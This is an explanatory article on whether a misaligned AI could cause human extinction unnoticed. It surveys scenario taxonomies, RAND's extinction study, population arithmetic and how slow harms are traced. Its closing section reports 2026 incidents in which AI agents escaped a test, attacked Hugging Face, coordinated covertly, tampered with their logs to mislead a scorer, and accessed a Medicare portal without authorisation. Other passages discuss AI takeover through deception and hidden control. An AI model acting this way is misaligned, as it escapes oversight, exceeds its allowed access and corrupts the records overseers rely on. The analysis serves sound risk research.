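# Could an advanced AI cause human extinction without people noticing? The proposed pathways and how plausible they are

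## What it would mean for humanity to die out without noticing

Human extinction is the death of every human being. It differs from the collapse of civilisation, which could leave millions of people alive, and from a disaster that kills most of humanity. Researchers have discussed for some years whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement on the importance of reducing that risk. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited AI researchers in history according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025).

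Most accounts of how AI might cause human extinction involve something nobody could overlook, such as a war fought with autonomous weapons or an engineered pandemic. Fewer writers have imagined slower, less direct routes, in which the environment might become unfit for human life, people might become infertile, large numbers of people might lose the wish to live, or the birth rate might fall and never recover. People living through such an extinction could mistake it for natural misfortune or the combined result of human choices.

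A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. An extinction is unnoticed if people fail to see the harm, its cause, or the AI's part in it until it is too late to respond. Other terms are used more loosely. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), points out that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans. A scenario in which almost everyone dies supports a claim of extinction only with a further argument that the survivors would die too.

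### Why a misaligned AI might harm people

Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they give an AI system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, gives the example of an automated law-enforcement system that is meant to reduce complaints but could suppress them and hide its own failures. While such systems are weak, people can see the gap between the proxy and the real aim and correct it. This becomes harder with more capable systems, partly because their actions grow too complex and too entangled with other automated systems for people to follow, and partly because a system that plans ahead will tend to resist changes to its goal. Money, computing power, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a system could come to treat people as an obstacle even if nobody had given it a hostile aim.

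An AI might also kill people without treating them as an obstacle. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a wholly indifferent AI would do so by taking the resources they need to live. It would not need the matter in human bodies, since using up the Sun's energy would also kill them, and it could harvest both the Sun and the living world. Critics dispute several steps in this reasoning. One reader, replying to 80,000 Hours on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that no plan in history has worked as perfectly as a sudden takeover would have to, that an AI could not test such a plan in advance, and that a slow accumulation of power would give rival AIs time to appear and fight one another. This objection applies mainly to a single grand plan and much less to a decline that nobody planned. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found existing systems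 incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though it also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

### The harm, its cause and the AI's part in it

People might not notice the harm, might notice it but mistake its cause, or might identify the immediate cause but never learn that an AI was responsible. A scenario's plausibility depends a good deal on which of these it requires.

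For the harm to stay hidden, people would have to die, or stop having children, without anyone noticing. If conceptions failed everywhere, every couple might at first blame private bad luck, but in less than a year empty maternity wards would reveal the problem. Published scenarios do not really describe hidden harm either. In one story by Critch and Tsimerman, the few surviving humans "do not notice this transition", but the transition is the building of a robot economy that no longer needs them. They have already lived through a world war that killed a large part of humanity. 80,000 Hours retells a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the AI hides its preparations and then everyone on Earth dies on one day, too fast for anyone to react.

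A hidden cause is much easier to picture. People might notice births falling and blame diet, stress or late marriage, when the damage came from everyday products that seemed harmless, as in the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's tale of a population machine. The AI's role is even easier to miss. A contributor to an online forum has imagined people who gradually stop wanting to live or to have children, and who believe they reached this conclusion themselves. They would know that the birth rate had fallen because they chose not to have children, but not that the AI had given them the idea.

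The difference arises because counting deaths takes less knowledge than explaining them. A registrar can record a death without understanding it, and an explanation can stay wrong for years while the count is right. For the harm to stay hidden, billions of people would have to keep missing the deaths around them. Those deaths would become easier to notice as they mounted, since nine tenths of humanity would have to die before the last tenth could die out. The ability to investigate would decline, however, because laboratories and registries need staff. Late survivors might be quite certain that humanity was dying out but have no way to find out why.

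People might also notice that they are dying out and be unable to stop it. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, people see that they are starving, know that machines have taken the farmland, and protest, but they no longer have the political or economic power to change anything. Such an extinction counts as unnoticed only if people failed to see it coming while they still had the votes and property to stop it.

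### Deliberate killing, side effects and processes without an author

Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios by whether anybody intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, the intent may be that of states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or an AI. These five categories cover every possible case, and a scenario that fits several goes into the first one listed. If someone intends to kill only some people and nearly everyone then dies, the scenario still counts as intentional. The unintentional category is too broad for judging what people would notice, because it combines the side effects of one agent's project with processes that no agent directs.

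Deliberate killing gives the killer a motive to hide it, but it can be hard to distinguish from killing as a side effect. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which the AI systems that run the world build an economy that doesn't need people, then harvest living things, including humans, for building material and fuel. They classify this as intentional killing, although the systems' goal is to get the material.

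Extinction would be a side effect if an AI caused it while pursuing some other goal. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes an AI that takes control of the Earth, loses interest in it and moves its work into space. It might shade the Earth by surrounding the Sun with energy collectors, or expose the planet to radioactive exhaust from its spacecraft. Such an AI would have little reason to disguise what it was doing, and people would easily notice the Sun dimming. Accidental extinction would also be hard to cause on Earth. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote in Scientific American that none of their own extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

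Where no single agent is responsible, the harm comes from many decisions that each make sense to whoever takes them. The farmland story belongs here, and Critch and Tsimerman tell it in steps:

- Language models take over business correspondence, and robots become so useful that professionals need one to keep up with their work.
- Some countries grant robots legal rights. Robots then join the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers, while humans become a minority of voters.
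- Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines pays better than farming it. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution that is harmless to machines rises.
- Within a few years of the world's abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

The story depends on many legislatures giving robots legal standing, a step that human voters could see and refuse. Its last step also leaves some people alive. But unlike most stories about a hostile AI, it requires no secrecy. Investigators would find no culprit, only public transactions whose total effect nobody had added up. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to ecology, where they say competitors and a shrinking niche threaten a species more than predators do. They cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an automated economy that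 continues without people. Critch and Tsimerman point to a related idea by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses control of its politics, economy and culture.

### An early catalogue of AI catastrophes

Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out infertility and falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and therefore more urgent to prevent, though they apologise in case the omission is a mistake. As a result, their taxonomy lacks some of the routes that people would be slowest to recognise. Turchin and Denkenberger's older catalogue, the fullest of the early ones, remains more useful for those routes. It was meant to collect the AI catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed and arrange them systematically to find others they had missed.

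Turchin and Denkenberger arrange the risks in a grid with two axes. One axis is the AI's power, which they expect to grow with time, so a risk's position on it indicates how long people have to prepare. This axis runs from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, through "young AI", which is roughly at human level or a little above and must still fight for its survival, to mature AI, which has taken over the Earth or spread beyond it.

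The other axis is where agency lies, which indicates whom preventive measures have to reach. Agency may lie with humans, who can blunder, attack on purpose, or accept a small chance of disaster for profit. It may lie with the AI, or in a bad relationship between an AI and the people directing it. It may be spread over many agents who drive one another into a bad outcome, as in an arms race. Or there may be no agency at all, as when a system that only answers questions recommends something that looks good but is harmful.

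The grid and the text around it include several dozen scenarios. The best-known is the paperclip maximiser, a mature AI with an arbitrary goal that uses people as raw material. Alexander's economy without people is much lower on the power axis, among the cases with many agents. A "superaddictive drug" is at the same level, under tools without agency. It combines AI-powered entertainment with brain modification, draws people away from ordinary life, and lowers both life expectancy and fertility. These gradual scenarios assume fairly weak AI. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a future in which narrow AI and robots shrink the human population and its role until, after about 100 years, people are like an endangered species. They expect this only if superintelligent AI never appears, or appears without causing a revolution.

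They claim that many AI risks are "orphaned", meaning that the literature has mentioned them but current scientific discussion leaves them out. They blame fashion and conflicts between rival groups of researchers. But researchers may also have dropped some ideas after examining them and finding them weak, so neglect alone is a poor guide to how seriously to take a scenario.

The catalogue is more useful for seeing the range of scenarios than for assessing them. Many get a paragraph or less, and Turchin and Denkenberger leave estimating their relative probabilities to future work. They deliberately left out some possible attacks to avoid giving terrorists ideas. By "catastrophe" they mean either human extinction or the end of civilisation, so including a scenario in the grid doesn't imply that everyone would die. Their dates have aged worse than the grid. They come from a 2017 survey, conducted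 before today's general-purpose chatbots, in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061.

### The proposed pathways

The proposed pathways to slow or indirect extinction come from academic papers, fiction and online discussion, and several include no timescale.

| Pathway | What people would take the cause to be | Timescale | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of farmland, with rising pollution | Industrial progress and market prices | A few years after the world abandons agriculture | Critch and Tsimerman |
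| Shading of the Sun, or radiation from spacecraft | A distant engineering project | None given | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| Extreme heating of the climate | Climate change | None given; the gases would persist for centuries or longer | RAND analysts, in Scientific American |
| Loss of fertility through everyday products | Unexplained infertility | None given | Lem, retold by Turchin and Denkenberger |
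| Loss of the wish to live or to have children | People's own considered decisions | Years to decades | A contributor to an online forum |
| Withdrawal into addictive entertainment | Personal taste | About 100 years to the position of an endangered species | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| An economy and politics that no longer need people | Ordinary competition and efficiency | About 100 years to the position of an endangered species, in Turchin and Denkenberger's version | Alexander; Turchin and Denkenberger; Kulveit and colleagues |

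## Why killing or sterilising nearly everyone is not extinction

A harm causes human extinction only if it reaches everyone or leaves too few people to recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) adds in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be insufficient. Humans live in such varied environments that few harms could affect them all equally.

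### Survivors and generations

Killing almost everyone would still leave many people alive. ThePrint reported a United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion people in 2024, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a projection of 8.3 billion for July 2026. If a harm spared 1 person in 10,000, about 820,000 of the 8.2 billion would survive, roughly the population of San Francisco. To leave only 5,000 survivors, it would have to spare no more than about 1 person in 1.6 million.

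Low birth rates take much longer to have a comparable effect. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, and about 2.1 keeps a population level. The United Nations puts the world rate at 2.25. If it fell to 0.7 everywhere and stayed there, each generation would be a third the size of the one before (0.7 divided by 2.1). The population would fall to about 300 million after three generations, about 1.25 million after eight, and just over 5,000 after thirteen. Thirteen generations would take about 400 years, at 30 years each. The real decline would start more slowly, because older and larger generations would still be alive. At a rate of 1.4, the same decline would take more than 1,000 years.

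This calculation assumes that every group keeps to the average birth rate for four centuries. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 belonged to communities where women had 4.2 children each, and their children did the same. Each generation, those communities would double while the rest of humanity shrank by two thirds. They would be the majority after six generations, and the world population would never fall much below 60 million. Real communities may not keep this up for that long, but a low average birth rate leads to extinction only if no such group exists or arises anywhere.

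In Popular Science's *If people stopped having babies*, the anthropologist Michael Little reasons that if all births stopped at once, there would probably be nobody left within a century, because very few people live beyond 100. There would be less time than that to find a remedy. The last girls born would reach the end of their childbearing years after 45 or 50 years, and a later cure would be useless unless clinics had stored eggs or embryos.

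Sterility would have to be complete, too. If it spared 1 person in 10,000 at random, only about 41 couples would have two fertile partners, even if all 8.2 billion people were in couples. But fertile people could take a test and look for one another, with hospitals, transport and a working economy to help them. Survivors of a disaster that killed the same proportion of humanity might have none of those things.

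### How few people are too few

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive and grow again. The figures writers apply to humans range from about 100 people to several thousand, partly because some are head counts and others are measures of genetic variety.

The best-known guideline is the 50/500 rule, which Franklin proposed in 1980. Under this rule, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term. Effective size is the size of an idealised population, with breeding spread evenly at random, that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the headcount. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a suggestion that the headcount should be 5 to 10 times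 the effective size, which would raise the two thresholds to headcounts of 250 to 500 and 2,500 to 5,000.

Biologists disagree about whether the rule is strict enough. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* reports that Frankham and colleagues want to double both numbers. Jamieson and Allendorf consider the original numbers sufficient, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in England and Wales. Estimates for particular species can be higher. Reed and colleagues estimated an average minimum population of 7,316 adults across 102 vertebrate populations.

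The evidence about humans is indirect. *Living on the edge*, which models the disappearance of the Neanderthals, counts any population below 5,000 as extinct. The model took that threshold from ecology as an assumption, so it isn't evidence that a population of 5,000 people would die out. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulates Neanderthal groups that started with between 50 and 5,000 members. With inbreeding as harmful as it is in modern humans, only the groups of 50 risked dying out from it.

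Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether humanity would survive a collapse of civilisation, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She points out that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly. This is good evidence against a genetic limit in the thousands, but weaker evidence about the survivors of a catastrophe, because those 350 people lived among millions of other Europeans and could trade with them.

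Small groups can also die out by chance. Even if women have enough children on average, some have none, and a group of a dozen could end because one generation happened to be all boys. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) simulated family lines that each began with a single woman. Every woman had a random number of children around a fixed average, each child's sex was random, and the line ended when a generation lacked either sex. At an average of 2.1 children, 94 of 100 lines died out within 20 generations. The paper concluded that fertility must exceed 2.7 children per woman to avoid extinction.

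That threshold applies to one woman's descendants and would be badly misleading for a country or the world, because a large population can lose most of its family lines without shrinking. Six of the 100 lines survived and kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that extinction is certain below 2.7. If 100 women each founded a line with the same odds, the chance of every line failing would be 0.94 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 500.

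The choice of threshold makes little difference in a slow decline. At a fertility rate of 0.7, a population of 5,000 would fall to 500 in about two more generations, adding some 60 years to the 400. The threshold matters more after a sudden disaster, although none guarantees safety. In a published review of *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, Mark Schwartz of the University of California, Davis, objected that setting a minimum viable population encourages managers to let numbers fall to the lowest permitted level, where mistakes are particularly harmful. A few thousand human survivors could be genetically viable and still die in a drought.

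### Isolated communities and refuges

Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill a given share of humanity and cause civilisation to collapse, and estimated how likely each would be to lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. Her estimates are rough personal judgements, and she spent only an hour or two on some of the questions behind them.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
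|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 820 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Less likely than not |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | More likely than not |

The judgements for 90% and 99.99% allow for ruined infrastructure and a severe but temporary change in the climate. The last two rows leave out these conditions, so the true odds could be worse.

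She is optimistic partly because the dead would leave supplies behind. Supplies that would last billions of people less than a year or so could support 800,000 for decades if they didn't spoil first, which would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish. Many would already know how. Rodriguez estimates that there are between 1 and 2 billion subsistence farmers, so a harm that spared 1 person in 10,000 would leave 100,000 to 200,000 of them if it struck farmers at the same rate as everyone else. Local knowledge matters a lot. The members of the Franklin expedition were fit and well supplied, but they died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia.

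The other reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate places. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This chance depends heavily on the number of groups. With 800,000 survivors, it would be the same if they lived in 800 groups of 1,000, but would rise to 45% if they lived in 80 groups of 10,000.

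The weakest assumption in this calculation, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Droughts and floods are local, and in 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century, they killed just under 0.2% of the world's people. A nuclear winter would affect every group at once, though not equally. An enemy that searched for survivors would make the groups much more likely to die together. Rodriguez considers hostile groups of people, but not an AI that keeps pursuing survivors.

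Isolation can also endanger survivors. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people were scattered evenly over the land in bands of ten, each band would need to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. She expects many of them to meet within a generation. If survivors avoided one another for fear of infection, the bands might remain too small to last, but she thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid contact for so long.

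A refuge, such as a remote island or a stocked shelter, protects people best from temporary harm. Its occupants can wait for an epidemic to end or for the sky to clear. They gain much less if the harm is permanent, such as a planet too hot for people, and a shelter does not help people who were already sterile when they entered it. Refuges are one of humanity's best defences, but they are therefore much less useful against the slow pathways if the harm reaches the people inside. People who drink from their own wells and seldom see a screen might escape both a contaminated product and a persuasive chatbot.

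### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could overcome this resilience. They tried to refute the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

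The three researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. For nuclear war, disease and climate change, they worked out what an AI would have to do to cause extinction. One convincing scenario would have been enough to refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among these three would not prove it.

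They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Firing them at the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Work on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, supports this conclusion. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave up to 3 billion alive. Another team expects less smoke and a milder outcome.

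The RAND researchers were less certain about pandemics. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that they could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer goes a little further in his article and calls a pandemic a plausible threat. He writes that the main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would still have to reach them.

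Other specialists doubt that disease alone could cause extinction. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician, told Scientific American that the immune system is too broad and effective a defence. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible route from a natural pandemic to extinction. For engineered diseases, he reports estimates of the risk ranging from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30 over the coming century. RAND's refusal to decide seems reasonable, since the estimates are so far apart and there is no precedent to check them against.

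The RAND team thought only deliberately heating the climate with very powerful greenhouse gases was a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it.

From the three cases they drew up a list of four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing;
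- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer and his colleagues say an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. The last requirement is hard to meet today because data centres depend on people to run power stations, make repairs and maintain supply chains. An AI that killed most people would therefore probably cause its own shutdown before it could kill the rest. Large numbers of capable robots would remove this protection.

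The first requirement is more doubtful. It holds for RAND's scenarios, none of which could happen by accident. But Soares's indifferent AI would have no such objective and could still kill everyone by using up the resources they need. RAND's list fits a deliberate attack better than an economy that gradually takes over the farmland.

The researchers also warn that a viable number of survivors would not guarantee humanity's safety. A small population in a ruined society would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could remain high. Luke Kemp, also quoted by Scientific American, considers a combination of disasters far more likely to end humanity than any single event.

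### An AI already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asked why an advanced AI would use only the three methods the RAND team chose. It mainly objected that the team measured how hard it is to kill everyone directly, when an AI could take control first.

Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any period. A commenter under the post adds that the AI would have no need to hurry, since it would probably stay in control.

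The Dutch example shows that a country can submit after a small loss of life. It is a weaker guide to how long control lasts, because the occupation ended after five years when Germany lost the war to other powers. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside power, but it would first have to overcome every state that might resist, including those with nuclear weapons. The Observatory offers little evidence that an AI could do this and acknowledges that its scenario is speculative.

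The Observatory is right that the survivor arithmetic would change if an AI did gain such control. One catastrophe that kills 99% of people leaves 82 million. Five in succession, each killing 99% of those who remain, would leave fewer than one person on average. In practice the later rounds would be harder, because the survivors of the first would tend to live furthest from everyone else. RAND's point still holds here, since an AI that controlled governments and cities might not have access to every inhabited valley and would still have to find the last few thousand people. With centuries to search and machines that needed no human upkeep, it might well succeed.

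One commenter complained that the Observatory had changed the subject, since the RAND team had deliberately studied only methods of killing. The complaint is partly right, because the RAND study is a good guide to whether a single attack could end the species but not to what might happen under an AI ruler that nobody could remove. Lost fertility or a low birth rate would be much more dangerous under such a ruler, which could stop people from finding a cure and prevent any community from growing again. But people would normally know they had lost control of their governments, so this kind of extinction would go unnoticed only if the AI ruled without their realising it.

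## How slow, worldwide harm gets noticed and traced to a cause

Before people can stop a slow harm, they have to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, and identify who is responsible. Researchers call the last two tasks "attribution". Registrars can detect a change in births within months, but scientists have sometimes needed half a century to agree on the cause of a harm that had reached almost everyone alive.

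### Seeing that something is wrong

In most countries the law requires families or hospitals to report every birth and death to a registrar. A doctor usually certifies the cause of death, and a national statistics office publishes the totals, often monthly and sometimes weekly. A harm can affect these totals even if nobody suspects it.

Excess mortality is the number of deaths beyond what would be expected from earlier years. It counts deaths regardless of their recorded cause, so it includes those that doctors misdiagnosed. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, while countries had reported only 5.4 million deaths from the disease.

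The same reasoning works for births. Suppose a country has 300,000 births a month, roughly as many as the United States. Births are largely independent of one another, so chance typically shifts the monthly total by about its square root, or about 550. If something prevented 1% of births, 3,000 would be missing, more than five times that amount. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about once in 50 million months.

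Small declines are harder to detect in small populations. In a town with 100 births a month, chance variation is about 10 births, or 10%, so a 1% fall would be too small to detect. Statisticians get around this by combining data from many towns or many months. Over a year, the larger country would have 3.6 million births and a chance variation of about 1,900, so they could detect even a fall of 0.2%, or 7,200 births.

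The harder problem is knowing how many births to expect. February is about 10% shorter than March, births vary with the seasons, and couples postpone having children when they are short of money. Births in the United States fell by an average of about 2% a year between 2014 and 2020 without any known poisoning or epidemic of infertility. If a hidden harm removed another 1% each year, births after 20 years would be 18% lower than they would have been without it. Statisticians would see the steeper decline, but they could not tell from the totals whether people wanted fewer children or had become less able to have them.

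To tell whether births are falling by choice or from a biological cause, researchers need evidence that birth registers lack, such as how long couples take to conceive, how many seek treatment, and how many children they say they want. If couples wanted as many children as before but took longer to conceive, a biological cause would be likely. Researchers could also compare births before and after a sudden change, or between affected and unaffected regions. A harm that grew gradually everywhere would allow neither comparison.

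Registration of births and deaths is weakest in poor countries. The World Health Organization estimated in 2021 that about four in ten deaths worldwide went unregistered, and about nine in ten in its African region. In 2024 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that the births of about 150 million children under five were unregistered. In poor countries demographers rely on censuses, usually ten years apart, and on surveys that ask women about the children they have had. The largest programme of such surveys lost its main funder in 2025, when the United States government cut foreign aid.

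A regional disaster could therefore stay out of the official figures for years. This is a serious weakness in public health, but it matters less for noticing an extinction threat, because a harm that threatened everyone would also affect countries that register nearly every birth and death.

### Finding the cause

Thalidomide, leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer show how long it can take to explain a harm. Explanations usually gain acceptance gradually, so the later dates are approximate.

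| Product | First sale | First serious warning of the harm | Wide acceptance of the cause | Delay from first sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961–62 | About 4 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924 | Late 1970s to early 1980s | 55 to 60 years |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987–88 | Nearly 60 years |

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Around 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers of affected children which medicines they had taken, and he warned the company in November 1961. A newspaper reported his suspicion on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug at about the same time. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published a similar warning in The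 Lancet that December.

Lenz and McBride had three advantages. The malformations had been so rare that a handful of cases in one city stood out, they appeared within months of the mother taking the drug, and most mothers had not taken it, so those mothers could serve as a comparison. Birth totals would not have revealed the harm, because West Germany had close to a million births a year and the drug harmed several thousand children there over four years.

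People knew early on that the additive in leaded petrol was poisonous. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. People did not yet know whether the small amounts of lead in exhaust fumes harmed the public. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. For about 40 years, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money. He argued that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm at the levels found in ordinary people.

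Researchers could not easily prove him wrong while everyone had lead in their blood, because they had no unexposed people for comparison. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had struggled with lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, estimated in 1965 that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. He and his colleagues later found evidence in old layers of Greenland ice that the air had once been cleaner. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with the most lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than children with the least. National surveys then showed that the average American's blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as refineries used less lead.

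Health research was one reason for the change, but the United States also needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun fitting to reduce other pollution. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that the gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the prediction. The United States banned most uses in spray cans in 1978, but production for other purposes continued.

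In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by more than a third. The station had measured ozone from the ground since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software marked very low readings as possible errors, and the NASA team was still checking them when the British published. In 1987 research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone was scarcest where a reactive form of chlorine was most plentiful. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

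The slow routes to extinction resemble leaded petrol more than thalidomide, since they would expose everyone and have effects that people could blame on something else. But the delays in the table overstate how long investigators would need. The ozone hole was about a decade old when scientists found it, although the gases that caused it had been on sale for half a century. Lead lowered test scores by a few points, while a harm capable of ending humanity would eventually have to be enormous and would attract far more researchers. On the other hand, the table includes only harms that somebody eventually explained, so the true average delay could be longer.

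Whether a 60-year delay would be fatal depends on how fast the harm worked. If all births stopped, 60 years would be too long, but nobody could overlook that, so the case of lead is a poor guide to how long the investigation would take. If the fertility rate fell to 0.7 instead, the world would still have about 900 million people after two generations.

A harm can continue long after people find its cause. Chlorofluorocarbons stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until about 2066, nearly 80 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. If a harm lasted that long, people would have to find its cause well before the damage became fatal.

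### Finding who is responsible

Once scientists had identified these products, everyone knew which companies had made them. An AI might be harder to trace, because people could understand exactly what had happened and still not know which system had done it or who was running it. Two intrusions into computer systems in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how long it can take to find out. Both involved agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

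In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company did not yet know which model had powered them.

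OpenAI did not know the agents were its own, so it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini dates this to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates it to 16 July. On 19 July an internal alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials its investigators had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. Willison writes that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were looking at the same incident.

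Hugging Face learned who was behind the intrusion roughly ten days after it happened, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The company shut down the research prototype that had led the attack and asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. They could reconstruct this because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. But Forlini reports that the agents had tampered with logs of their own actions, mainly to mislead the test's automated scorer, so investigators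 can't always assume that such records are intact.

The second case happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian authorities, whose agency Services Australia runs the portal, did not notice. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregate figures and no individual medical histories.

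OpenAI found the incident only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review its models' past activity. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show what followed:

- By 12 August, 55 days after the access, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public.
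- Staff read the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness in its portal.
- The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI had sent the email.

The public heard about it on 24 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the first access and the email. OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident for nearly two thirds of that time, and for the rest it knew but had not told the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

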